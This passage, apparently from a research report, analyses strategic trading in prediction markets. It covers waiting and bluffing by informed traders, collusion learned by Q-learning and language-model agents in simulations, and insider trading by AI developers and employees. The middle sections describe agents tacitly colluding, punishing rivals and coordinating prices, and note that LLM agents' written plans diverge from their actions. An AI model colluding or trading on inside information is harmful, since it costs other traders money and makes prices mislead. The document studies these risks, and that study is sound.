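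All these theorems are about automated market makers, and they assume that traders don't mind risk, have no stake outside the market and know how everyone's information relates to the event. Traders can also be tempted to wait in an order book. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues point to earlier work on financial markets in which a trader who is the only one with some information profits most by revealing it gradually.

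Some markets even give people who trade only once a reason to hold back. In a dynamic parimutuel market, the winners share all the money staked, so later bets change what earlier shares pay. The market's probability is calculated from the number of shares sold on each side and is not the same as the share price. Chen, Reeves and colleagues work out what a trader should do if that probability starts at 50% and someone who knows the outcome will trade after her. If she thinks the event has an 80% chance, she should move the market's probability only to 64%. If her estimate is between 50% and about 71%, she shouldn't trade at all.

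### What people do in the laboratory

In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Jian and Sami (2012) tested these predictions on people. They ran markets with scoring rules and varied whether the participants' information was complementary. Participants traded in a fixed order in some markets and whenever they liked in others.

When the order of trading was fixed, people with complementary information delayed their trades more, and the price took longer to reflect what they knew. But they did not bluff more. This fits the two-bit example, where waiting earns more than bluffing when the opponent is suspicious. Participants may also have disliked deceiving others or not thought of bluffing.

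The predictions failed when people could trade at any time, which is how real platforms work. Gao and colleagues infer from the experiment that behaviour depends heavily on whether traders think about what others know. A fixed order probably makes such reasoning easier, because Alice knows when Bob will trade and that she will get another turn. Even so, the markets with a fixed order were more accurate overall.

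In *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007) ran laboratory betting pools like those at a racetrack and found that two rule changes made the pools more accurate by removing misleading strategic bets. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues describe one of the changes as a form of discounting that encouraged people to bet earlier.

### Paying less for later trades

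Dimitrov and Sami also proposed discounting later trades in scoring-rule markets. The market multiplies each trade's gain or loss by a factor that shrinks over time. In the version that Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues describe, the factor for the i-th trade is δ^(i−1), where δ is between 0 and 1. The market still rewards honesty on each trade considered on its own, because shrinking every possible payoff by the same proportion doesn't change which price is best.

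In the two-bit market, a trader who holds a 1 earns $34.7 by waiting until the third round and $14.4 by trading honestly in the first. Waiting becomes less profitable than honest trading when the factor applied to third-round earnings falls below 14.4/34.7, or about 0.41. If the factor for round i is δ^(i−1), this happens when δ falls below about 0.64.

This assumes that Bob infers nothing from Alice's silence. When Alice has a 0, honest trading earns her $28.8, so waiting stops being more profitable once the discount factor falls to 0.83. Between 0.41 and 0.83, she has a stronger reason to trade immediately with a 0 than with a 1. If Bob realised this, he would start to treat silence as a sign of a 1. Waiting would then earn Alice less with a 1 too, so a milder discount might be enough to deter her from waiting against a thoughtful opponent.

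Bluffing is harder to eliminate. At a discount factor of 0.40, Alice would still profit by bluffing with a 0 if Bob trusted her enough to raise the price to 0.99. But if she can only trade honestly or act as if she had a 1, in equilibrium she bluffs about 3% of the time when she has a 0, compared with 33% without discounting. Bob can therefore raise the price to 0.97 instead of 0.75.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues accept that some bluffing may remain, but they prove that in every equilibrium between two traders with independent information, discounting makes the market's expected error shrink exponentially with the number of trades. They measure this error by the profit still available to someone who knows everything the traders know.

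In the two-bit market, for example, each trader can secure at least $21.6 on average by trading honestly, so at most $13.1 of the available $56.2 can be wasted. If the market pays only half for third-round trades, half of the profit left for that round is wasted. An equilibrium can therefore leave at most $26.2 after the second round, compared with the $34.7 that waiting leaves without discounting.

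Discounting also has drawbacks that this proof doesn't cover, because the proof assumes that traders have all their information at the start. In a market that lasts for months, much of the useful news arrives late, and a factor of 0.40 would cut the reward for trading on it by 60%. Late manipulation would also become cheaper. Pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.70, as in the earlier example, would cost the manipulator $3.5 on average instead of $8.7, and the reward for correcting the price would fall by the same proportion.

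*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) adds that a badly designed discount can make an honest prediction lose money on average, so that traders prefer to say nothing. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, instead design scoring-rule markets in which honesty is the best strategy without restrictive conditions on traders' beliefs. This increases the organiser's possible loss, and they show that no design can achieve the same result with a smaller possible loss than theirs.

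### Which conditions learned agents change

The following points about learned agents are deductions from these theorems and the two-bit example, except where they recall an experiment.

Reinforcement learners often have a discount factor of their own, which makes later rewards count for less during training and so limits how long they will wait. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a learner with a 1 in the two-bit market would wait up to 87 steps. After that, the expected $34.7 would be worth less to it than $14.4 now. At one step a minute, that is just under an hour and a half. The person training the agent can change how long it waits by changing the discount factor. A language-model agent has no such setting in its trading instructions, and it is harder to predict how long it would wait.

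Repetition makes it easier to discover that waiting pays. Averaged over both bits, waiting earns Alice $13.1 more per market than honest trading, but luck hides the difference in any one market. She would need to try each strategy about 65 times for the difference to reach two standard errors. Few people see 130 comparable markets, but an agent could see that many in a simulation within minutes. It could then learn to wait without anyone having explained the strategy to it. (Agents that learned to hold back as a group would be colluding.)

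Other traders can also learn from repeated markets. On Polymarket, they can study a wallet's past trades and stop trusting one that often reverses its bets. But a bluffer can open a new account, and a trader who waits leaves no misleading trades to find.

Modelling an opponent is easier when the opponent is a program. In the two-bit market, bluffing with a 0 beats honest trading if Bob responds by raising the price above 0.75, and beats waiting if he raises it above about 0.78. Alice can only guess how far a human Bob would raise it. If Bob is an agent running on a publicly available model, her operator can test copies of that model on invented markets and measure its response. A small change in Bob's instructions could make those measurements inaccurate, so keeping the instructions private would give his operator some protection.

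Language models mostly failed Galanis's puzzle about a price that hadn't moved, which suggests that they are poor at inferring information from an unchanged price. An informed trader who waits earns the full $34.7 against an agent that infers nothing from such a price. The experiment did not test whether agents would choose to wait, and newer models may reason better.

Overlapping information instead encourages traders to trade early, because waiting gives others time to find the same information. Chen, Reeves and colleagues give an example in which Bob has a 50% chance of seeing the same coin as Alice and otherwise sees nothing. Alice does best by trading honestly at once.

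The same applies in the two-bit market if Bob always sees his own bit and has a chance q of also finding Alice's. Waiting with a 1 then earns her (1 − q) × $34.7, which is less than $14.4 once q exceeds about 58%. Ten rival agents, each with an independent 10% chance of finding her bit, would be enough, because there is a 65% chance that at least one would find it. Agents should therefore have little reason to wait if they all search the same websites, and more reason if they have private data, especially inside knowledge from a developer that no rival can find.

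Separate sources make a group of agents more accurate if the agents trade on what they know, but can also give each agent a reason to hold back.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their estimates are correlated even once the outcome is known, and the theorem that guarantees honest trading doesn't cover them. If they all have the same information, they will probably still race to trade on it. But if the model has misjudged the question, racing will move the price to the wrong value sooner, and the other copies won't correct it because they share the mistake.

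## Collusion among learned agents

Agents that race to trade on the same information compete away much of its value. They could often earn more as a group by trading less aggressively, at the expense of whoever trades against them. Collusion is joint behaviour that raises a group's profit above the competitive level. Learned agents might arrive at it without anyone planning it.

### How a coalition beats a payment rule

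In the simplest example, a company pays two forecasters separately and docks each one's fee by the square of their error. One forecaster puts the chance of an event at 0.4 and the other at 0.8. The table compares their combined loss when they report honestly and when both report 0.6.

| Reports | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
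| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Colluding cuts the forecasters' combined loss by 0.08, half the squared difference between their beliefs, whatever the outcome. Each forecaster expects their own error to increase by 0.04, so the two have to share the proceeds, which is easy if one operator runs both. The company pays more and no longer learns that they disagreed.

Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, showed that a coalition whose members disagree can make a riskless gain this way, which they call arbitrage, under any proper scoring rule that pays every forecaster. Contests in which forecasters stake money against one another have the same weakness. Suppose four forecasters each receive the group's average squared error minus their own. If two of them collude as above, they gain a total of 0.04 at the expense of the other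 two. Chun and Shachter add that an intermediary such as a web portal could assemble the coalition and keep the surplus. A firm that supplied forecasting agents to many customers would be well placed to do this.

Later work found payment rules that close the gap. Yiling Chen, Nikhil Devanur and colleagues addressed the case where forecasters stake money in *Removing arbitrage from wagering mechanisms* (2014), and *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) covers forecasters who are paid directly. A coalition could still find reports that every member expected to raise its total pay, though not with certainty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) offers two rules that also prevent this.

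An LMSR needs no such repair if the coalition's members trade one after another. Because the LMSR is path independent, their combined payoff is the same as for a single move from the first price to the last. With b = 100 and a starting price of 0.50, suppose the first forecaster moves the price to 0.40 and the second moves it to 0.80. Together they gain $47.0 if the event happens and lose $91.6 if it doesn't. If the second stopped at 0.60 instead, they would gain $18.2 or lose $22.3. Both the gain and the loss are smaller, so there is no riskless profit. Like a single trader, the coalition does best by moving the price to its honest joint estimate.

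This protection disappears if an outsider trades between the members. A coalition that trades both before and after the outsider is in the same position as Alice in the two-bit market and can gain by bluffing or waiting.

### Telling collusion from similarity

Agents that trade alike may be colluding, or they may just have the same model and data. One way to test for collusion is to make one agent compete harder for a while and watch how the others respond.

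| Kind of joint behaviour | What keeps it going | What happens if one member competes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Messages or a common plan | The others punish it, if the agreement includes a penalty |
| Tacit collusion backed by punishment | The threat of lower profits later | The others compete harder too, and the member ends up worse off |
| Shared training bias | Training that undervalued competing hard | The others don't react, and the member earns more |
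| Mere similarity | The same model, data or instructions | The others don't react, and the group had no extra profit to lose |

Punishment alone can't show whether an agreement is explicit or tacit. Showing that it is explicit takes evidence of messages or a plan. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling a shared bias collusion when there is no agreement or intent. That objection to the word is reasonable and matters for deciding who is to blame, but it matters less to someone who reads the price as a forecast, because the price is wrong either way.

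### Punishment learned by trial and error

Research on learned collusion largely follows *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues. They simulated two firms that repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each firm used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. After every period the algorithm updates one entry:

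Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) Q(s, x) + α [profit + γ max Q(s′, x′)]

Here s is the situation, x is the action taken, and s′ is the situation that followed. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ is the weight on future profit. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries one at random, and it does this less often as training goes on.

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them. The formula has no term for a rival, but the situation includes last period's prices, so the table can record that undercutting leads to less profitable situations. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment and forced one firm to cut its price. The other firm cut its own price by 1.3 times as much one period later, and the first firm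 lost money overall.

The original algorithms needed about a million periods to learn to collude, or 114 years at one price change an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced Q-learning with a newer method that generalises from each result to similar prices, and reached collusion in about 50,000 periods, or six years. The collusion was less reliable, since punishment made undercutting unprofitable in only 36% of the cases tested.

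Some evidence comes from a real market, German petrol stations. Frick recounts a study by Assad and colleagues in which margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years after nearby competitors had both adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one had. The study did not directly test the stations' algorithms for punishment, so the higher margins are compatible with several of the explanations in the table.

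### A market with informed speculators

Colluding is a different problem for traders than for shops, because traders can't see one another's orders and the price also moves for reasons other than their trades. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning traders could still collude under these conditions.

The model is based on Kyle's, which also underlies Hanson and Oprea's argument. Each period has a new asset that pays its true value, which averages 1, when it expires at the end of the period. Two or more speculators know that value exactly and choose how much to trade, alongside the usual noise traders. Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below the long-run average and selling when it is above. The market maker sets the price to avoid both holding a large inventory and mispricing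 the asset.

Two speculators can gain if both trade less. Suppose the asset is worth 1.60, its price starts at 1.00 and rises by 0.10 for every 100 units bought, and noise traders stay out.

| Speculators' behaviour | Units each buys | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 200 | 1.40 | 40 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 150 | 1.30 | 45 each |
| One cheats on the cartel | 225 and 150 | 1.375 | 50.6 for the cheat, 33.8 for the other |

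The cartel earns more because its smaller orders leave the price further from the true value. But either member can earn an extra 5.6 in a single period by buying more, so the cartel is unstable unless something deters both from doing so.

### Two routes to the same profit

Dou and colleagues gave each algorithm the last price, the last true value and the current true value. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and trained the algorithms until no strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. They scored profits on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the cartel level).

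In a market with little noise and many investors who ignored news, two speculators scored about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. In the example above, a score of 0.75 would mean that each speculator buys 175 units at a price of 1.35 and earns a profit of 43.75.

The threat of punishment sustained the extra profit here. Each speculator traded cautiously unless the last price had moved further than cautious trading would explain. Both then traded aggressively, which cost them both money. Dou and colleagues showed this by adding unexpected noise orders. A noise order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on later trading. Noise orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off aggressive trading of similar size in the next period, and a weaker round in the one after. When the researchers hid the last price from the algorithms, the extra profit fell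 to zero, which is good evidence that the algorithms used the price to monitor one another.

The algorithms learned this pattern without reasoning about rivals. Early in training, aggressive orders had the highest estimated value because the other speculator was trading at random. Once both speculators had settled on aggressive orders, those orders earned little and their estimated value fell. Eventually, cautious orders had the higher estimated value after moderate price moves. Placing cautious orders led to more moderate price moves, which reinforced the choice.

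With a lot of noise, the price no longer revealed what the other speculator had done, and the speculators no longer punished each other. When Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to trade harder for a period, it earned more and the other earned less, and both then went back to their old orders. Yet profits were still well above the competitive level.

The cause was a bias in what the algorithms learned. Suppose an aggressive order earns 51 on average and a cautious one 45, and ignore future profits. With Dou and colleagues' learning rate of 0.01, one unlucky period that loses 1,000 lowers the algorithm's estimate for the aggressive order to about 40. The algorithm then stops choosing that order, except at random, so the estimate is slow to recover. A lucky period has no lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps choosing the order and soon corrects its estimate. Large orders are more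 exposed to noise, so the algorithms abandon them too often, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

Over-pruning also became dominant when few investors ignored news, even when there was little noise. The market maker then concentrated on pricing the asset correctly and inferred more from every order. Speculators had to trade cautiously to protect their information, so noise became the main influence on the price, and they could not use the price to monitor one another.

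More market noise weakens collusion based on punishment but strengthens collusion based on over-pruning. Making the algorithms less patient reduces the first kind and barely affects the second. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory could prevent punishment while making over-pruning worse. Adding speculators, up to nine, generally reduced the extra profit from both kinds of collusion.

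Tran and Yu's check supports the over-pruning result. Their trading market had no investors who ignored news, so Dou and colleagues' theory would predict over-pruning there. The Q-learners' orders were 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel's, but neither trader reacted when the other traded more aggressively. A trader who did so gained extra profit equal to 23% of what a competitive trader earns in a period. The bias disappeared when the algorithms also learned from what other orders would have earned.

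### The cost to price accuracy

Collusion of this kind makes prices underreact to information. In the example, the price ends 0.20 below the true value when the speculators compete, 0.25 below it at a score of 0.75 and 0.30 below it in a full cartel. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the noise traders' orders. Cartel orders in the example are three-quarters of the competitive size, so by this measure the price under a full cartel carries 56% as much information as it does under competition. In the simulations, more collusion meant less informative prices and larger errors, whichever mechanism produced the collusion.

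The speculators push the price in the right direction, so this isn't price manipulation as usually defined, but they stop too early. Their behavior resembles the strategic waiting of a single informed trader, except that several traders with the same information hold back together, even though competition should have made them trade faster.

In the low-noise market, nearly all of the speculators' profits came from the investors who ignored news. Those investors lost about 108 per period on average, and each speculator gained about 54. With more noise, the profits came partly from noise traders. On a prediction market, the equivalent losers would be people who bet that a price will drift back to its usual level, or who trade for reasons unrelated to the event.

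It is unclear whether the effect persists with many traders. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024) found prices below the competitive level, without punishment, among 100 learning traders who chose what share of their wealth to invest. Pastushkov contrasts this with a 2022 study of dealers by Cartea and colleagues, in which five competitors were enough to restore competitive prices and collusion seemed to need identical algorithms that began learning at the same time.

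### Language models as sellers

Language models might collude more readily than Q-learners, since they can exchange messages and their training data includes text about cartels. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put five sellers and five buyers in a market similar to an order book, which matched bids with offers over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the study takes $90 as the competitive price. The main tests used GPT-4.1.

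| Condition for sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a monitor reading them | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from a chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could exchange messages tried to coordinate more often, and their asking prices rose and drew closer together. But they earned less on average, though the margins of error for profit overlap. The averages imply roughly 43 sales per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so the higher asking prices seem to have driven buyers away. The experiment is stronger evidence that these models will attempt collusion than that they are good at it. It also suggests that instructions influence them strongly, because a demand for high margins affected their behaviour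 more than the threat of losing a trading licence.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied how differences between agents affect collusion. They had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, play Calvano and colleagues' pricing game, and ran each condition ten times. They told "patient" agents to value future profits and "myopic" agents to consider only the current period. The agents could not exchange messages.

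| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one seeing its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
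| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience, data and type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one tended to follow. Mixing models of different sizes may therefore do little to prevent collusion, even if it makes their forecasts more varied.

Keppo and colleagues understate collusion among three or more sellers because they compare those sellers' prices with the competitive price for two. Under their demand formula and default settings, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the mark-ups are 46%, 23% and 15%. Three agents charged $2.00, the price a monopolist selling all three products would charge. Five agents never settled on a common price, but still charged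 more than the competitive price.

### Is anyone enforcing the cartel?

High prices don't show whether the agents would punish a cheat. Keppo and colleagues wanted to see whether punishment would emerge on its own, but they did not force an agent to cheat to test its rival's reaction. Tran and Yu copied a running market, made one agent cheat in the copy, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. They used this method to study what reinforcement learning teaches small language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B.

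The result depended on the rival the model had trained against. After training against copies of itself, the model charged a fixed mark-up close to the competitive one and ignored price cuts. After training against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high because the rival would match any cut. Two such agents together earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. Neither reacted to a 10% price cut, so either could have earned more by undercutting the other.

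Training against a rival that regularly undercut produced agents that matched price cuts. A pair of these agents earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, almost the same as the previous pair, but unlike that pair they fully matched a 10% cut. This made such a cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Even in those runs enforcement was weak, because cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

None of the language models discovered the more effective response, a costly price war that would have stopped the rival from undercutting. In about 40,000 replies to a cheating rival, each of the nine runs tried a price war only 5 to 23 times, too few to learn from. When the researchers inserted price wars into training, the model learned to wage them, mostly in situations similar to those where they had been inserted. Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they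 had 30 times as much experience.

The trading results are closer to prediction markets, and they showed even less sign of collusion. None of the language models that traded without special training or instructions punished a rival, and they earned no more than competitive traders would. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive intensity. Qwen3-0.6B, when trained against itself, sometimes earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, slightly more than a cartel should earn. But it had merely learned to order an amount equal to the asset's value, and it did the same when trading alone. In a market half as deep, the same rule would have produced orders 40% larger than the competitive ones.

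Agents' written plans don't reliably predict what they will do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its replies in the pricing game, and it did match price cuts. Several open models also wrote about retaliating but never did. Agrawal and colleagues' coordination scores are based on the sellers' written reasoning, so the scores may overstate how far the sellers would have gone to enforce an agreement.

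Tran and Yu trained models of at most four billion parameters for a few hundred rounds of updates. Frontier models in late 2026 are far more capable, and with longer training they might learn strategies that did not appear in these runs.

### From simulations to prediction markets

None of these studies tested collusion in a live hybrid market. Whether their results apply to a given prediction market depends on how closely it resembles the simulations. The comparisons below are inferences from the models.

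Short contracts most closely match Dou and colleagues' model, in which each asset is new and soon expires at a known value. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin markets settle 288 times a day if they run around the clock, and bots already account for more than half the volume there, so the same agents can meet repeatedly. In an election contract, traders have no reason to hold back at the end, because nobody can punish them after the last trade. If everyone foresees this, threats of punishment shortly before the end won't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade. Learned agents may not reason this way, but a market that happens once every four years also gives them little chance to learn a punishment by experience.

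Monitoring is easier on Polymarket than in the simulations. An agent can look up which wallets traded more and doesn't have to guess from the price, as it would on Kalshi. Keppo and colleagues give a formula for how much patience collusion requires when cheating may go unnoticed. If the cheat earns D, a loyal member C and a competitor N, and others notice cheating with probability r, each member must weight the next period's profit by at least

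(D − C) / [D − C + r(C − N)]

With the profits from the speculators' example (50.6, 45 and 40), the required weight is 0.53 if cheating is always noticed, 0.92 if it is noticed one time in ten and 0.99 if it is noticed one time in a hundred. The formula assumes that punishment lasts forever and never starts by mistake. A member of a Polymarket cartel could also cheat from a new wallet, making the public record less useful to the others.

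Outsiders are a bigger obstacle to collusion. Suppose a third trader learns the true value in the example and joins a market where two cartel members buy 150 units each. The newcomer's best order is also 150 units, which raises the price to 1.45 and halves each cartel member's profit to 22.5. Anyone can open an account on a large platform, and hundreds of accounts can act as market makers in a single day of five-minute contracts. Even if many of these accounts had the same owners, there would probably be far more competitors than the two to nine in most of the simulations. Collusion is more plausible in small markets, or where only a few agents have the relevant information.

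Over-pruning can also produce collusion, without any threat of punishment. It requires no monitoring and no future meetings between the same traders, only similar training in a noisy environment. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues note that all their speculators used identical algorithms and settings, which helped collusion but wasn't strictly necessary. They compare traders that rely on similar foundation models to a cartel organised by a common supplier. Copies of one model already tend to make the same forecasting errors, and they could also inherit the same bias against trading.

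Prediction market payoffs make such reluctance hard to detect. The simulated asset's exact value is known when it expires, but an event contract pays only $1 or nothing. If colluding agents left contracts at 65 cents when the true probability was 70%, about 336 such contracts would have to settle before the five-point gap exceeded two standard errors. Short-term Bitcoin markets could supply that many within days or weeks, but elections never will.

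How the market sets its price also affects whether agents can gain by colluding. Dou and colleagues' speculators gain by holding back because each one's order worsens the price for the other. Under an LMSR, two traders with the same information share a fixed reward. With b = 100 and a true probability of 0.70, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 earns them a combined $8.2 on average, however they divide the trades. Stopping early leaves some of that money for someone else, which could help them only if an outsider then makes a mistake. Order books offer more scope for collusion. Market makers, for example, could all keep a wide gap between their offers to buy and sell. Pastushkov cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which learning market makers did this.

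Few agents could learn to collude from live trading alone. Dou and colleagues' algorithms took at least 20 million periods to settle down, which would be 190 years of consecutive five-minute contracts. Frick's took 50,000, or about six months, but in a simpler market without noise. Operators are more likely to train agents in simulators, which can run millions of periods quickly, so the simulated rivals will shape what the agents learn. An operator who trains an agent against rivals that undercut it, only to make it more robust, might produce an agent that enforces high prices when it meets a copy of itself.

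## Agents whose developers know or influence the outcome

The learned agents in those simulations traded on values that neither they nor their developers could affect. On a real platform, a developer may know the outcome before the public does, or may decide it. Markets on AI products are an obvious example, because a company that supplies the model behind trading agents also chooses when to release its next model.

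### Four ties between agents and developers

Each of the ties in the table resembles something that economists or lawyers already study, but none of the likenesses is complete.

| Tie | Established concept | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gives an agent private knowledge | Insider trading | The developer may own the knowledge, so using it betrays nobody |
| One operator runs many agents | Common ownership | The operator controls every trade and doesn't just share in the profits |
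| One update changes many customers' agents at once | A common shock | The developer knows about the update in advance and picks its date |
| An agent or its developer can change the event | Outcome manipulation | Deciding the event may be the developer's ordinary business |

Insider trading is usually a breach of trust. Prediction markets ordinarily have no company whose shareholders an insider could betray, so CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) favours the "misappropriation" theory, which prohibits using information in breach of a duty to its owner. An employee who bets on an employer's secret breaches such a duty. A developer probably doesn't breach one by telling its agent the release date of the developer's own product, but it would if the secret belonged to a customer. A learned agent could also pick up a secret from confidential documents in its training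 data without anyone intending it.

When the same investors own shares in competing firms, known as common ownership, the firms may have less reason to compete. Those investors rarely set the firms' prices themselves, but an operator with fifty agents can write the instructions for all of them. The operator is therefore one trader with fifty accounts, even if other traders think the accounts reflect separate opinions.

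An update to a model that many trading agents use can act as a common shock, an event that moves many traders at once, as a surprise interest-rate decision does. Suppose agents on one model hold 30% of the money in a market, and an update raises their estimate of an event's probability from 50% to 60%. Smart and colleagues' formula gives a price rise of at least 3 cents. The developer can run the new model on open questions before releasing it and buy wherever its estimates are higher than the old model's. The developer could then profit from the update without knowing anything about the events themselves.

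Outcome manipulation usually involves someone who ought to be neutral about the result, such as a referee who has bet on the match. A developer has no duty to be neutral about its own release date and can move it for many legitimate reasons, so it is hard to establish what the developer would have done without the bet.

### Should insiders trade?

Defenders of insider trading appeal to the purpose of prediction markets. Robin Hanson told Fortune that "You want them trading" because the point of the price is to inform decisions (Roytburg, 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*). Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, similarly argue that stock markets direct capital to companies, while a prediction market's main product is the information in its prices, which trading on superior information usually improves.

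It's less clear how much of the accuracy comes from insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, in which 3.14% of accounts (about 54,000) were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The study identified only 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on non-public information, so most of the informed traders seem to have relied on skill rather than inside information. A few insiders could still matter a great deal on questions where nobody else knows anything.

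Insiders also have a reason to keep the price wrong while they buy, because any increase caused by their buying makes their next shares more expensive. Before the US-Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, one Polymarket account placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, put the account's profit at about $553,000. Its trades gave anyone watching the price little more than an hour's warning.

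In an earlier paper, *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007), Hanson himself set out the main objections to insider trading in company shares. Ordinary traders lose on average to better-informed ones and so become less willing to trade, a problem economists call adverse selection. Insiders may also reveal secrets that a firm wants to keep, or sabotage the firm to profit from knowing about the damage first.

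Mitts and Ofir tried to measure how much money insiders take from other traders. They screened Polymarket's trades from February 2024 to February 2026 for five signs of inside knowledge, such as unusually large bets placed shortly before an event. The screen flagged 210,718 cases of a wallet trading in a given market. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than expected, or roughly $680 per case. Profitability was one of the five signs, so these bets would have won more often than average even if nobody had inside information. Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million a lower bound because they left out sales and positions under $500, but it probably also includes profits from some traders who were skilled or lucky.

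Some evidence suggests that insiders haven't driven away market makers, who are the first to lose to a better-informed trader. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Informed trades moved prices more in "single-name" markets than in broad ones, yet the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider there, and market makers earned twice as much per contract. Market makers covered their losses to insiders with money from ordinary bettors, who bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly settled at No and might eventually stop doing so.

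Who pays for an insider's profit also depends on the type of market. Other traders pay in an order book, and the organiser pays under an LMSR. Someone who bought before the insider and holds until settlement gets the same payoff whether or not the insider trades.

The objection about secrets is strongest for military operations. US prosecutors accuse a soldier of betting $33,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, which he had helped to plan, and making roughly $400,000. Hanson accepts that such bets can endanger an operation, but he replies in Roytburg's article that any law stopping government employees from trading should, by the same logic, stop them from talking to reporters. The comparison is imperfect. Reporters don't usually pay their sources and can leave out dangerous details, whereas traders earn money by leaking a secret through their bets, and earn more when the secret is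 more surprising.

The two sides disagree less about tampering than they might seem to. Macey and Enriques would let lawfully informed traders trade but refuse to list "corruption-prone" contracts, those whose outcome a trader can materially influence. They compare this with life insurance, where the law won't enforce a policy on a stranger's life because the holder would gain from the death. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport's temperature sensor to win bets on the weather, a method that would be cheap to copy.

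People who know an outcome in advance can often influence it too. For example, an engineer might know that a product will be late because their own part of it is late. A rule that bars everyone with influence would therefore exclude some of the best-informed traders.

### Bets on AI releases

Markets about AI products have become common on Polymarket and Kalshi, according to The Information, and have already led to suspected insider trading. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 who, Fidji Simo, its CEO of Applications, told staff, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report, OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or the trades.

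The same report describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, that flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of Sora and GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Another new wallet made more than $16,000 in November 2023 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive, and never traded again.

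The browser bets are the most suspicious of these, though the evidence is circumstantial. Unusual Whales used account age as one of its signs, so it was bound to flag many new wallets. The 13 wallets might belong to one person or many, and the bets might have been based on a rumour rather than an employee's knowledge. No public evidence connects the wallets to the person OpenAI dismissed.

Other cases look similar. The Information reported that in December 2025, four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. A Google software engineer faces criminal charges over bets on the company's confidential data. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that the engineer risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. In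 September 2026, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

These were human trades. An agent that a developer had supplied with the same information could have made every one of them.

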